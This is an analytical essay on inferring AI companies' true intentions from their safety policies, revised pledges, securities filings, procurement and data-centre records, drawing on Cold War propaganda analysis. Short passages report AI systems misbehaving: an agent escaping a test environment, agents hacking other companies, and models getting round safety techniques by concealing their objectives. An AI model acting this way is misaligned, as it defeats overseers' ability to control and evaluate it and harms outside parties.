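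The analysts then supposed that China was annoyed and that Moscow wanted to placate it, and worked out how Soviet propaganda would change. It would probably stress the equality of the two partners, for instance, and stop describing the Soviet Union as China's teacher. In fact, Soviet references to equality fell, and the "teacher" theme held steady. There were some hints that Moscow was trying to placate China. A commentary for Russian listeners quoted a Chinese source crediting the Soviet Union and Stalin with every Chinese achievement, while the Mandarin version said only that the Chinese people were grateful for Soviet aid and full of praise for Stalin. On balance, though, the analysts rejected the idea that Moscow was making a concerted effort to win China over.

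This second test is the best part of the study, because the evidence could have contradicted the theory. The analysts also rejected a popular argument that Soviet reticence about the Far East was a sign of trouble, on the grounds that Moscow always spoke more vaguely about local affairs than the ally concerned. And they admitted that coverage of Korea had fallen generally since early 1951, which might explain part of the change in the anniversary articles.

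They did not predict the split, however. They reported friction over aid and status, found no sign that China would leave the bloc as Tito's Yugoslavia had, and judged that relations had not deteriorated overall. Ford's *The CIA and Double Demonology* recounts how the case for a split built up gradually afterward. A 1953 study noted Moscow's cool response to the claim that Mao had added to Marxist theory, which mattered because the leader of the Communist world was supposed to settle such questions. The word "conflict" first appeared in a report in November 1954. In 1956 the *People's Daily* attacked the Soviet "cult of the individual" and listed Stalin's mistakes, while hailing Mao as a great leader. From 1958 the analysts could also point to Moscow's chilly treatment of China's communes, the vast collective farms that Beijing presented as a model for others.

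### Why Washington took until 1960

The CIA set up a group in 1956 to study relations between China and the Soviet Union, but the formal estimates, which the intelligence agencies had to agree on, changed slowly. The 1956 estimate held that common aims would prevent any significant weakening of the alliance until at least 1960. The 1959 estimate acknowledged many differences but concluded that the two governments had no feasible alternative to the alliance. Another, in 1960, still expected the forces holding them together to remain stronger than those dividing them for five years. The agencies did not agree until 6 December 1960 that the differences were so basic that a genuine resolution was unlikely.

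Ford gives several reasons for the delay. The two governments were still cooperating in public, and most policymakers believed that the West faced a single Communist enemy. Senior CIA officers watered down drafts, and one analyst who refused to recant received a bad performance report. Some specialists in Communist theory argued that the quarrel could not be serious because, in Marxist terms, its contradictions were "non-antagonistic". ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA* adds that earlier purges had removed from the State Department and the intelligence agencies many people who might have taken a more nuanced view of China.

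The sceptics had a reasonable objection. Until about 1960 there was little hard evidence of a Sino-Soviet split, and to many readers the reports looked like guesswork. Allies often have different priorities, so a change in the number of articles about aid is perhaps only slightly more likely if an alliance is failing than if it is merely strained. Scholars outside government were doubtful too. In 1961 Zbigniew Brzezinski, later President Carter's national security adviser, called talk of a prolonged or worsening split "naive".

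Other kinds of evidence changed the estimate. In July 1960 Moscow abruptly ordered its technical experts home from China, which obviously hurt both sides. Delegates from the two parties clashed at a series of international Communist meetings. Most important, American and friendly intelligence services obtained copies of many of the angry letters the two parties had been circulating, including one in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced the Chinese as "madmen" who were seeking war. The letters confirmed what the analysts had been inferring from the press. Even then, a few CIA officers still believed the Soviet defector Anatoly Golitsyn's claim that the two governments had staged the quarrel.

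Ford's account should be read with some caution, because he was one of the analysts he calls heretics and he wrote after events had proved them right. His article also doesn't count the times analysts saw a quarrel in the newspapers when none existed. Ford says that knowledge of Chinese and Russian history chiefly convinced the analysts: the border wars, the territory Russia had taken, and Moscow's support for Mao's opponents in the 1930s and 1940s. Because they already thought a quarrel more likely than their colleagues did, the same articles brought them to a firmer conclusion.

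### Whether AI companies write this way

These methods depended on the control that the governments in Berlin, Moscow and Beijing had over their media, which meant that a change of wording was usually something a person in authority had wanted. AI companies have much less control over what their people say. Employees publicly call for a slowdown without speaking for their employers, and executives improvise in interviews, so a new phrase on a podcast may not reflect any company decision.

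Companies write some texts more carefully than others. Lawyers check securities filings, and Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety policy, so a sentence deleted from either probably reflects a choice. The wartime rule about authority applies well here, so an analyst should keep approved documents separate from staff remarks. FBIS faced a related problem when controls on the Soviet press loosened in 1956 and again in the late 1980s. In 1956 some of its analysts wondered whether they would soon be out of work, but they found that systematic reading mattered more than before.

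Company records are also short. An analyst of Chinese warnings had 495 earlier ones to compare with the latest, but Anthropic has published a safety policy only since 2023 and has rewritten it substantially since. An analyst can notice that a pledge has been removed, but has too few cases to establish what usually happens afterwards. Companies launch products more often, so an analyst could build a version of the V-weapon rule by recording how long each company normally takes to release a model after promising it.

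Such a rule should not be extended to larger promises. Goebbels feared that the public would remember what he had said about retaliation, and a company that promises paying customers a model next month has a similar reason to worry. But an executive who predicts AGI within five years can move the date with little embarrassment, and may attract investors in the meantime. The British assumption that a promise must be roughly sincere because breaking it would hurt doesn't hold for such predictions.

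An AI company's audiences are also harder to separate. The 1952 analysts could compare what Moscow told Russians with what it told the Chinese, and the British could give special weight to what Goebbels told Germans. A company's blog post addresses all its audiences at once, and its wording is a compromise among them. When a company does address one group at a time, as in a share prospectus or testimony to a legislature, an analyst can compare the versions. If a risk appears in the prospectus but not in the testimony, the first question is whether the law required the company to mention it to investors.

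## Reading a developer's roadmaps, safety policies and promises

AI companies publish few enough promises that one person can read them all. It is harder to tell which ones would survive once they became expensive to keep. Companies reword their policies, delete old pages, and use the word "commitment" for things that nobody could ever show they had failed to do. It helps to work through the texts in the same order each time:

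1. Collect every version, with its date, using web archives for deleted pages.
2. Set each version beside the one before and mark what the company cut, softened, narrowed or added.
3. Separate commitments from aims.
4. Find the exceptions, including those in definitions and footnotes.
5. Compare what the company tells investors, staff, regulators and the public.
6. List what the company used to say and no longer does.

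### Commitments, aims and exceptions

Here, a commitment is a statement that an outsider could in principle show the company had broken. OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that its "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". No event would prove that OpenAI had broken this, so it is an aim, however sincere.

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 makes a real commitment, which the software developer Manton Reece singled out in *Today's AI safety posts* (2026). As Reece quotes it, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. An evaluator who found the model doing such research on the tenth day would know that Anthropic had broken the commitment.

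The exceptions to a promise are often in the sentence that defines what it covers. In July 2023 seven companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these covered only models more powerful overall than the best in the industry at the time. A company whose models trailed the leaders could therefore sign without committing to anything. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the comparison to each signatory's own best model. The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

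Comparing what a company tells different audiences takes more work, because companies rarely publish the texts side by side. For Anthropic in autumn 2026, it would have meant comparing Amodei's essays with the share prospectus and a leaked draft AI bill. Old statements are easier to find, because critics collect them. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argued for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes Altman as saying in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". OpenAI set up a for-profit arm two years later, and anyone who had kept the 2017 statement would have noticed that Altman could no longer repeat it.

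### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels and listed the safeguards each level required. Firstpost quotes the company's pledge to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the rewritten policy that it had defined the early levels in detail and deliberately left the later ones largely blank. A careful reader could have seen that the company had therefore promised to stop until it met requirements it had not yet written, and that it could technically keep the promise by writing easy ones.

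The 2023 policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. By 2025, a footnote added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The company used very similar reasoning when it dropped the pledge in 2026, so the change was less sudden than the headlines made it seem.

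The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the strictest safeguards moved into the second group. The promise to delay now applies only under conditions that depend on competitors. Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as targets it will publicly grade itself against rather than "hard commitments". One goal is to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security, which Anthropic could do without making anything more secure.

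Anthropic promised less about stopping but more about reporting, and some of the new promises are firmer. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which anyone can check. It also promised to have outside experts review the reports in certain circumstances, although its models at the time did not yet require this.

The executive who spoke of competitors "blazing ahead" was Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that he also said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a stronger version of this argument from the policy itself, that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

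Anthropic's announcement adds two other reasons. First, the company's tests were worse at detecting danger than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, it judged that no company could meet some of the highest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the top standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

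Some of these reasons are better evidence of what changed than others. Anthropic could only learn of the trouble with the tests by running them. Competition was already fierce when the company made the pledge in 2023, so it can explain the reversal only if Anthropic had expected governments or rivals to follow its example and they did not. Anthropic says it had hoped they would. Other companies adopted similar policies within months, but governments acted slowly.

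Mowshowitz thought the new version gave up almost all hard commitments and replaced them with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. He still preferred an open reversal to a silent one, and thought the worst option would have been to change the policy quietly just before a release.

### Deception or a change of mind

Critics who suspect bad faith rely mostly on what Anthropic's staff said about the old policy. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong post of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told the critic to hold the company to it. They contrasted it with earlier, vaguer promises not to push AI capabilities forward, which many employees denied anyone had made. If this account is right, the company gained outsiders' trust with a promise that it later withdrew before it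 could become a burden.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop such policies in 2023 and now works for Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had hoped company policies would become a minimum standard for regulation if governments took AI risk seriously. If they did not, such policies might be the best available. Another commenter on LessWrong replied that Karnofsky himself had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

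The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. People often promise to accept a penalty they don't expect to face. Anthropic says it wanted the policy to force its own staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching and training models, and the threat of a pause gave that requirement force. Because such a threat works only if people believe it, staff had a reason to describe it as firm, whether or not the leadership had decided what it would do if the conditions for a pause were met.

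How Anthropic made the change is some evidence against deliberate deception. A company that had never meant the pledge could have written weak requirements for the blank levels and claimed to be in full compliance. Anthropic says it rejected this option, and it announced the reversal before its models had reached those levels. Openness also limits the damage from a reversal, so a dishonest company might choose it too. If an honest company would be this open 70% of the time and a dishonest one 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1.75, which would raise a 50% chance of good faith to about 64%. Notes from 2023 on what the leaders expected to do when the pledge came due would be far more informative.

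Whether Anthropic lied or changed its mind matters less for predicting what it will do next than for judging what it says about its present intentions. In either case, it revised a burdensome promise when rivals were close, and an outsider should expect the same pressure to act on its current promises. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. If the company changed its mind in February and did not lie earlier, it may fully mean this.

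### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised to give the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

OpenAI's pledge was more specific than most because it had a number and a deadline. But "to date" limited it to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, that amount would have been only 2.5% of the total three years later. The wording also didn't make clear whether the team would get its share steadily or mostly at the end.

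Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had been struggling to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

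Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* found their reply long-winded and vague, and the reply did not mention the 20%. A defender could argue that the deadline is not until July 2027 and that safety work in other teams should count, but this is hard to test because OpenAI never published a running total. People who had lost an internal argument over resources also had a motive to present the figures unfavourably. Still, the team that was to receive the computing power has not existed since 2024, and several people separately described the same refusals to Fortune.

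For outsiders to check a pledge, there would need to be an agreed way to measure whether it is being kept and someone independent to do the measuring. Anthropic moved partway toward this in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how the company allocates its computing power and says that embedded outside evaluators will monitor such measures. These are disclosures, not promises, but a later promise about safety research could build on them.

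### How often companies keep their promises

The largest attempt to check AI companies' promises covers the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect insider threats. They scored 16 companies using material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

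The companies scored lowest on preventing theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17%, or about eight passes in 48, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study measures how much companies disclose, so a zero does not mean that a company broke its promise. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no company document good enough to prove compliance, and they excluded news reports and leaks. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent protection for its weights has good reason not to describe it in public. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly don't develop models. The scores can also overstate compliance, because the evidence is what companies chose to write about themselves.

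To get a base rate for promises kept, an analyst has to guess how much companies do without documenting it. If they documented three-quarters of what they did and made no false claims, the 53% would imply that they had satisfied about 71% of the indicators. That is a reasonable starting point for promises that are easy to keep. Many of the commitments asked for things large companies would have done anyway, such as safety research or education schemes, and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody required companies to show what they had changed.

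Promises that are burdensome to keep need a separate, lower estimate of how often they are kept, and there are very few cases to base it on. Anthropic kept one when it put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, though it says the burden was reasonable. It withdrew its promise to pause before it had to act on it. OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had promised, according to Fortune. A common rule for tiny samples is to add one success and one failure before dividing, which here turns one in three into two in five, or 40%. Leaving out the pause pledge, because it was never tested, gives 50%. Neither figure is robust, because broken promises get more press than kept ones.

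### The proposal to limit how capable AI becomes

In late November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model that typically gives the correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would commit not to train models below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

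Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people should change over time, and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make this commitment.

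As a commitment, the statement binds OpenAI to very little. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI could train a much larger model tomorrow without contradicting the statement. Altman and Brockman also wrote, without attaching any condition, that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

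That is too harsh, because a proposal for a joint agreement can't bind its author before anyone has agreed. OpenAI's actions alongside the proposal are better evidence. Pachocki published the company's perplexity figures and acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that the disclosure was a real sacrifice. A company that only wanted to sound responsible could have made the proposal and kept the numbers private. OpenAI also reports that when an agent broke out of a test environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models "at a real competitive cost", though that description is its own.

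In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, and that even a global surveillance regime might fail. That was a forecast about the whole world, whereas the 2026 statement is a preference about what OpenAI itself would do, so the later statement isn't a reversal. The three also floated a cap on how fast AI capability could grow each year. OpenAI's leaders have therefore supported limits in principle for three years, and in 2026 they added a way of measuring and some data.

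Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own curve and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game the limit, and the limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the measure leaves out. Kaplan also wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". As with OpenAI's principles, an outsider could not name a date on which Anthropic would have broken this. Anthropic has already published the curve, so that is not a commitment it could later break.

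Kaplan's objections to a perplexity limit are weak evidence that Anthropic is against limits. It is fair to suspect that Anthropic objects because this limit would suit OpenAI, since any single measure favours whichever company makes more of its progress by other means. But people with no stake in either company raised the same problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged that a limit would be good but less good than other ways of slowing AI down. To show how a developer could game the limit, they argued that it could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would score worse on ordinary text but be hardly less useful. They also noted that Pachocki had himself listed progress outside pre-training among the weaknesses of his idea.

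Anthropic's 14-day rule constrains it more than anything in the exchange over perplexity. The rule has gaps, because Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier and can keep using its previous model for the same research. Amodei acknowledged that 14 days is much shorter than the delay of 60 days or more that he discussed elsewhere in the essay. In September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. As in its February policy, Anthropic recommended a strict rule for everyone and adopted a milder one for itself.

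### Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing

The people who propose these limits also say that their products could cause a catastrophe, and many listeners suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) describes three versions of the suspicion. One is that the warnings are advertising, since a product dangerous enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a business. Another is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is that frightened governments will allow only a few large companies to build AI.

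The opposing view treats the warnings as statements against interest. Courts in many countries give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who made it, on the theory that people seldom lie to their own disadvantage. By the same reasoning, people would believe a carmaker that announced its brakes might fail.

Alexander, who considers all three theories clearly false, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 10% or more. This makes it hard to claim that executives invented the danger, but it is weak evidence about their motives, since people can use a justified fear as advertising.

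His other main argument is that many of the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, which is better evidence of sincerity. Amodei, for instance, dates his own work on AI risk to 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. Leaders who held these beliefs before they had shares to sell cannot have invented them for that purpose, although they can still choose to repeat them when it helps a sale.

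Both sides tend to conflate whether executives believe the warnings with whether they will act with restraint. Amodei's long record supports the view that he believes them. It is much weaker evidence that he will act with restraint, because he also argues that leading companies can pull others towards safer practice, which gives someone who is sincerely worried a reason to stay in the lead.

The theories also predict that companies would reveal different details. A company using danger as advertising would talk about the power of future AI in general and avoid embarrassing facts about its current products. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked other companies does not fit that theory well. A company seeking regulatory capture would draft rules that burden smaller rivals or replace stricter rules.

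On this last point the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways than the proposed Frontier Act, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. A company that honestly wanted one national standard might also have drafted a bill that overrode state law, so the bill supports Sacks's charge only weakly. The principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These limits would slow Anthropic well before they affected a small competitor, whose models are far too weak for them to apply.

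## Reading procurement records, filings and building projects

Anthropic's leaders spent the autumn of 2026 asking their industry to slow down, while the company kept signing contracts for more computing power. The contracts are good evidence that Anthropic expects to need it, but they do not prove that the leaders were insincere.

Records of what a company has done are harder to fake than its statements because other organisations rely on them. A utility plans a substation around a request for power, and a supplier hires workers to fill an order. A company that sent them false requests would lose its deposits, and the utility and supplier would have documents of the requests. Hiding a record is much easier than forging one. Indian officials hid their preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests from satellites, and a company can hide its purchases by ordering through a partner or adding a confidentiality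 clause to a contract. So analysts can usually believe what a record contains, but they should not infer much from failing to find one.

A data centre's purpose is harder to establish, because a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the afternoon, run research experiments overnight and process documents for a defence ministry the next day. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic developed over several years to decide which work runs on which chips, across equipment from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Such software lets a company change what a data centre is used for without altering the building or its permits.

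### Tenders, awards and deliveries

A government purchase usually goes through three steps:

1. The buyer publishes a tender, which describes what it wants.
2. Suppliers bid, and the buyer publishes an award notice with the winner's name and often the price.
3. The supplier delivers, and the buyer tests the goods and pays. Buyers rarely publish much about this step.

The specification in a tender is the best clue to purpose, because bidders have to know what the product must do. But a tender shows only that some office wanted the product, and the buyer may withdraw the tender if the budget changes or no suitable supplier bids. An award shows that the buyer has committed money, but not that the product arrived or worked.

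CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has twice used procurement records to study how the Chinese military buys AI. CSET explained in 2021 that most earlier analyses had focused on what the military hoped to do with AI, because it publicises its hopes and keeps its actual capabilities secret. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) therefore examined what the military was buying. It identified roughly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment among about 66,000 procurement records published between April and November 2020.

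The second study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covered 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. It sorted the winners into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms from outside the established defence industry. China's leaders want the military to draw more on civilian companies, and the notices can be used to test how far it does. Of the 15 organisations that won the most contracts, 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. The electronics group CETC, the aerospace group CASC and the arms maker NORINCO won the most contracts among state-owned enterprises.

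The two studies don't establish that purchases nearly tripled, although the first found about 44 AI contracts a month and the second about 119. The first study counted equipment contracts, while the second counted award notices. The researchers may also have defined AI differently, and the Chinese word for "intelligent" appears in the names of many products that are merely automated. The military could also have published a larger share of its notices in the later period. To identify a trend reliably, someone would need to repeat the same count with the same method.

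Secrecy also biases the results, sometimes in a direction an analyst can work out. Classified contracts do not appear in public notices, and they probably go mostly to established defence contractors, which already have the clearances. If so, the notices understate these contractors' lead, and CSET's main finding is better supported than it looks. The missing contracts also make the notices a poor guide to the most sensitive projects. An outsider who found no tender for a huge military training cluster would learn very little about whether one existed.

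American records have a different weakness. Asia Times, citing a Congressional Research Service report, notes that the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. An analyst could fairly have inferred that all four meant to serve the military, but Anthropic's award did not show that it and the department had agreed on what its models were for. By February 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

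### What securities filings add

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, so they check the text before it goes out.

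A filing is very good evidence about facts, such as what a company owes and who controls it. It is decent evidence about decisions, because a company takes a serious legal risk if it misleads investors about what it has already decided. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because a company can honestly report a plan and later drop it without the original filing becoming a misstatement.

Filings also arrive late. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, but the public version did not appear until 26 October. Before then, outsiders could have learned a good deal from other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them by Anthropic. One was SpaceX's S-1 in May, which, according to Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, disclosed that Anthropic would pay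 $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029.

Either side could leave that contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was bound to about three months' payments, or $3.75 billion, though newspapers could report it as a $45 billion commitment. Anyone using a contract as a costly signal should first check for an exit clause.

The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) are most useful for showing who would decide on a pause. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to shareholders. Ordinary investors therefore could not outvote the founders over an expensive pause. If Anthropic fails to pause when its policy says it should, shareholder pressure will be a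 weak excuse, although the company will still care about its share price when it raises money or pays staff in shares.

The filing's most specific plans concern computing power. Forlini reports that Anthropic had committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on it. Anthropic also plans to lease data centres of its own through a programme called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to account for a growing share of its compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. He may have added the SpaceX deals (up to $120.5 billion) and the Direct leases ($125.2 billion), which Forlini lists separately and which would bring the total to between $788 billion and $813 billion. Within about a week Anthropic had amended the filing, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported a total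 of $895.4 billion. An analyst has to check what each total includes before reading the increase as a change of plan.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic tells investors it would lose to its rivals without doing this. He thinks Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The filing is better evidence than an interview would be, since Anthropic could be sued over its contents. But investors want growth, so the company had reason to stress ambition and play down any willingness to give up revenue. The filing agrees with Anthropic's safety policy on whether the company would stop alone, but the same leadership approved both, so they should not count as two independent sources.

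### Reading the risk factors

Every S-1 has a section of risk factors, in which the company lists what could hurt its investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this section took up 93 of 335 pages in Anthropic's filing and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. Length is a poor measure of danger, since Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not known for warning about human extinction, had 50,400 words.

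Lawyers pad the list of risks because leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit, while an extra paragraph has almost no downside. American law protects many forecasts by established public companies if they come with suitable cautions. That protection does not cover initial public offerings, so companies going public have another reason to warn about everything.

In a filing, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence that insiders know something new, because journalists with no inside knowledge could write a similar warning. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor about the collapse of civilisation before the filing appeared. Anthropic also had a defensive reason to include the warning. Commentary in The State of AI had pointed out that a serving Anthropic researcher had already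 given grave warnings on record, so a filing that played down the risks would have contradicted the company's own staff.

The warnings written in the present tense are much more informative. American courts have found it misleading to describe a harm as merely possible when it has already happened, so lawyers have reason to separate "could" from "has". According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It also disclosed that the models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. An outsider can treat the first two statements as facts about 2026 and the last as a forecast.

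*Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic as telling investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. A company that promised to stop at a certain speed, and fully intended to, could therefore pass that speed without knowing. This would be a limit on the company's ability to notice the acceleration and not a sign of bad faith, but it should lower an outsider's estimate that the company would stop in time.

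Because the risk section is so padded, changes between versions can be more useful than the text. Rijo noted that the amended filing contained new passages on AI safety. An analyst would want to know whether the SEC had asked for them, something had happened inside the company, or the lawyers had simply had more time. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after finishing its review, and an analyst can often find the answer there.

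### Buildings, power and chips

Large data centres are hard to hide because a developer or its landlord needs land, planning permission and a grid connection, and the applications often appear a year or more before the site opens. Satellite images can then show the construction's progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, uses these images and permits to estimate how much power the largest sites can draw. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building is a good guide to how much power the chips inside can draw.

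If an image shows 100 chillers, each able to remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, and a fifth of them are spares, the site can run at about 120 megawatts. That is enough for about 86,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 generation, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking. It is enough for only 60,000 newer chips at 2 kilowatts each, though these could do far more work. The estimate of power is fairly solid, the count of chips is rougher, and the amount of computing depends on a guess about which chips the owner installed. The building may also be half empty, because owners often put up the shell first and fill it in stages.

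Chip shipments help to narrow that guess. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU chips for Google's systems in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. The computing power in those shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. It grew faster than the number of chips because the newer chips were more powerful, so counting only chips would miss much of the growth.

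Chip shipments do not show who will use the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put the world's total at around 20 million H100 equivalents, and the low end of its tentative estimate of OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was about 10%. Most of the world's AI chips were not being used to build or run the leading laboratories' models.

The name on a data center can be very misleading about whose models run there. Much of Anthropic's computing has come from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. From May 2026 it rented time on Colossus, a cluster belonging to SpaceX, which develops its own AI models. Daily satellite images of Colossus would not reveal whose model was running there. Forlini reports that even under Anthropic Direct, partners will secure the land and power and manage the sites. Searching permit databases for "Anthropic" would miss most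 of the company's capacity.

The reason for a purchase can be unclear even when the buyer is known. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which took it from an operating profit the previous quarter to a loss. It may have needed the capacity because customers were using Claude more than expected, or because it wanted to train something quickly. The accounts don't show which, though a later breakdown of the cost between research and serving customers might.

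### Job adverts and research papers

Job adverts are often the first public sign of a project, since a company has to hire before it can build. They can show where a team is, what skills it lacks and sometimes what it is working on. An advert for someone to negotiate with electricity companies in a particular region may appear months before any planning application. If a company that has promised better security advertises no security posts for a year, that is mild evidence that it isn't keeping the promise.

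Job adverts are only mild evidence because good engineers often change jobs through personal contacts, without any advert. Companies also leave adverts up after filling a post, or keep a general one open to collect applications. A single listing for a "superintelligence" researcher may reflect what attracts applicants more than what the work is. It is safer to count advertised posts by type each month and look for changes, as the wartime analysts did with German radio.

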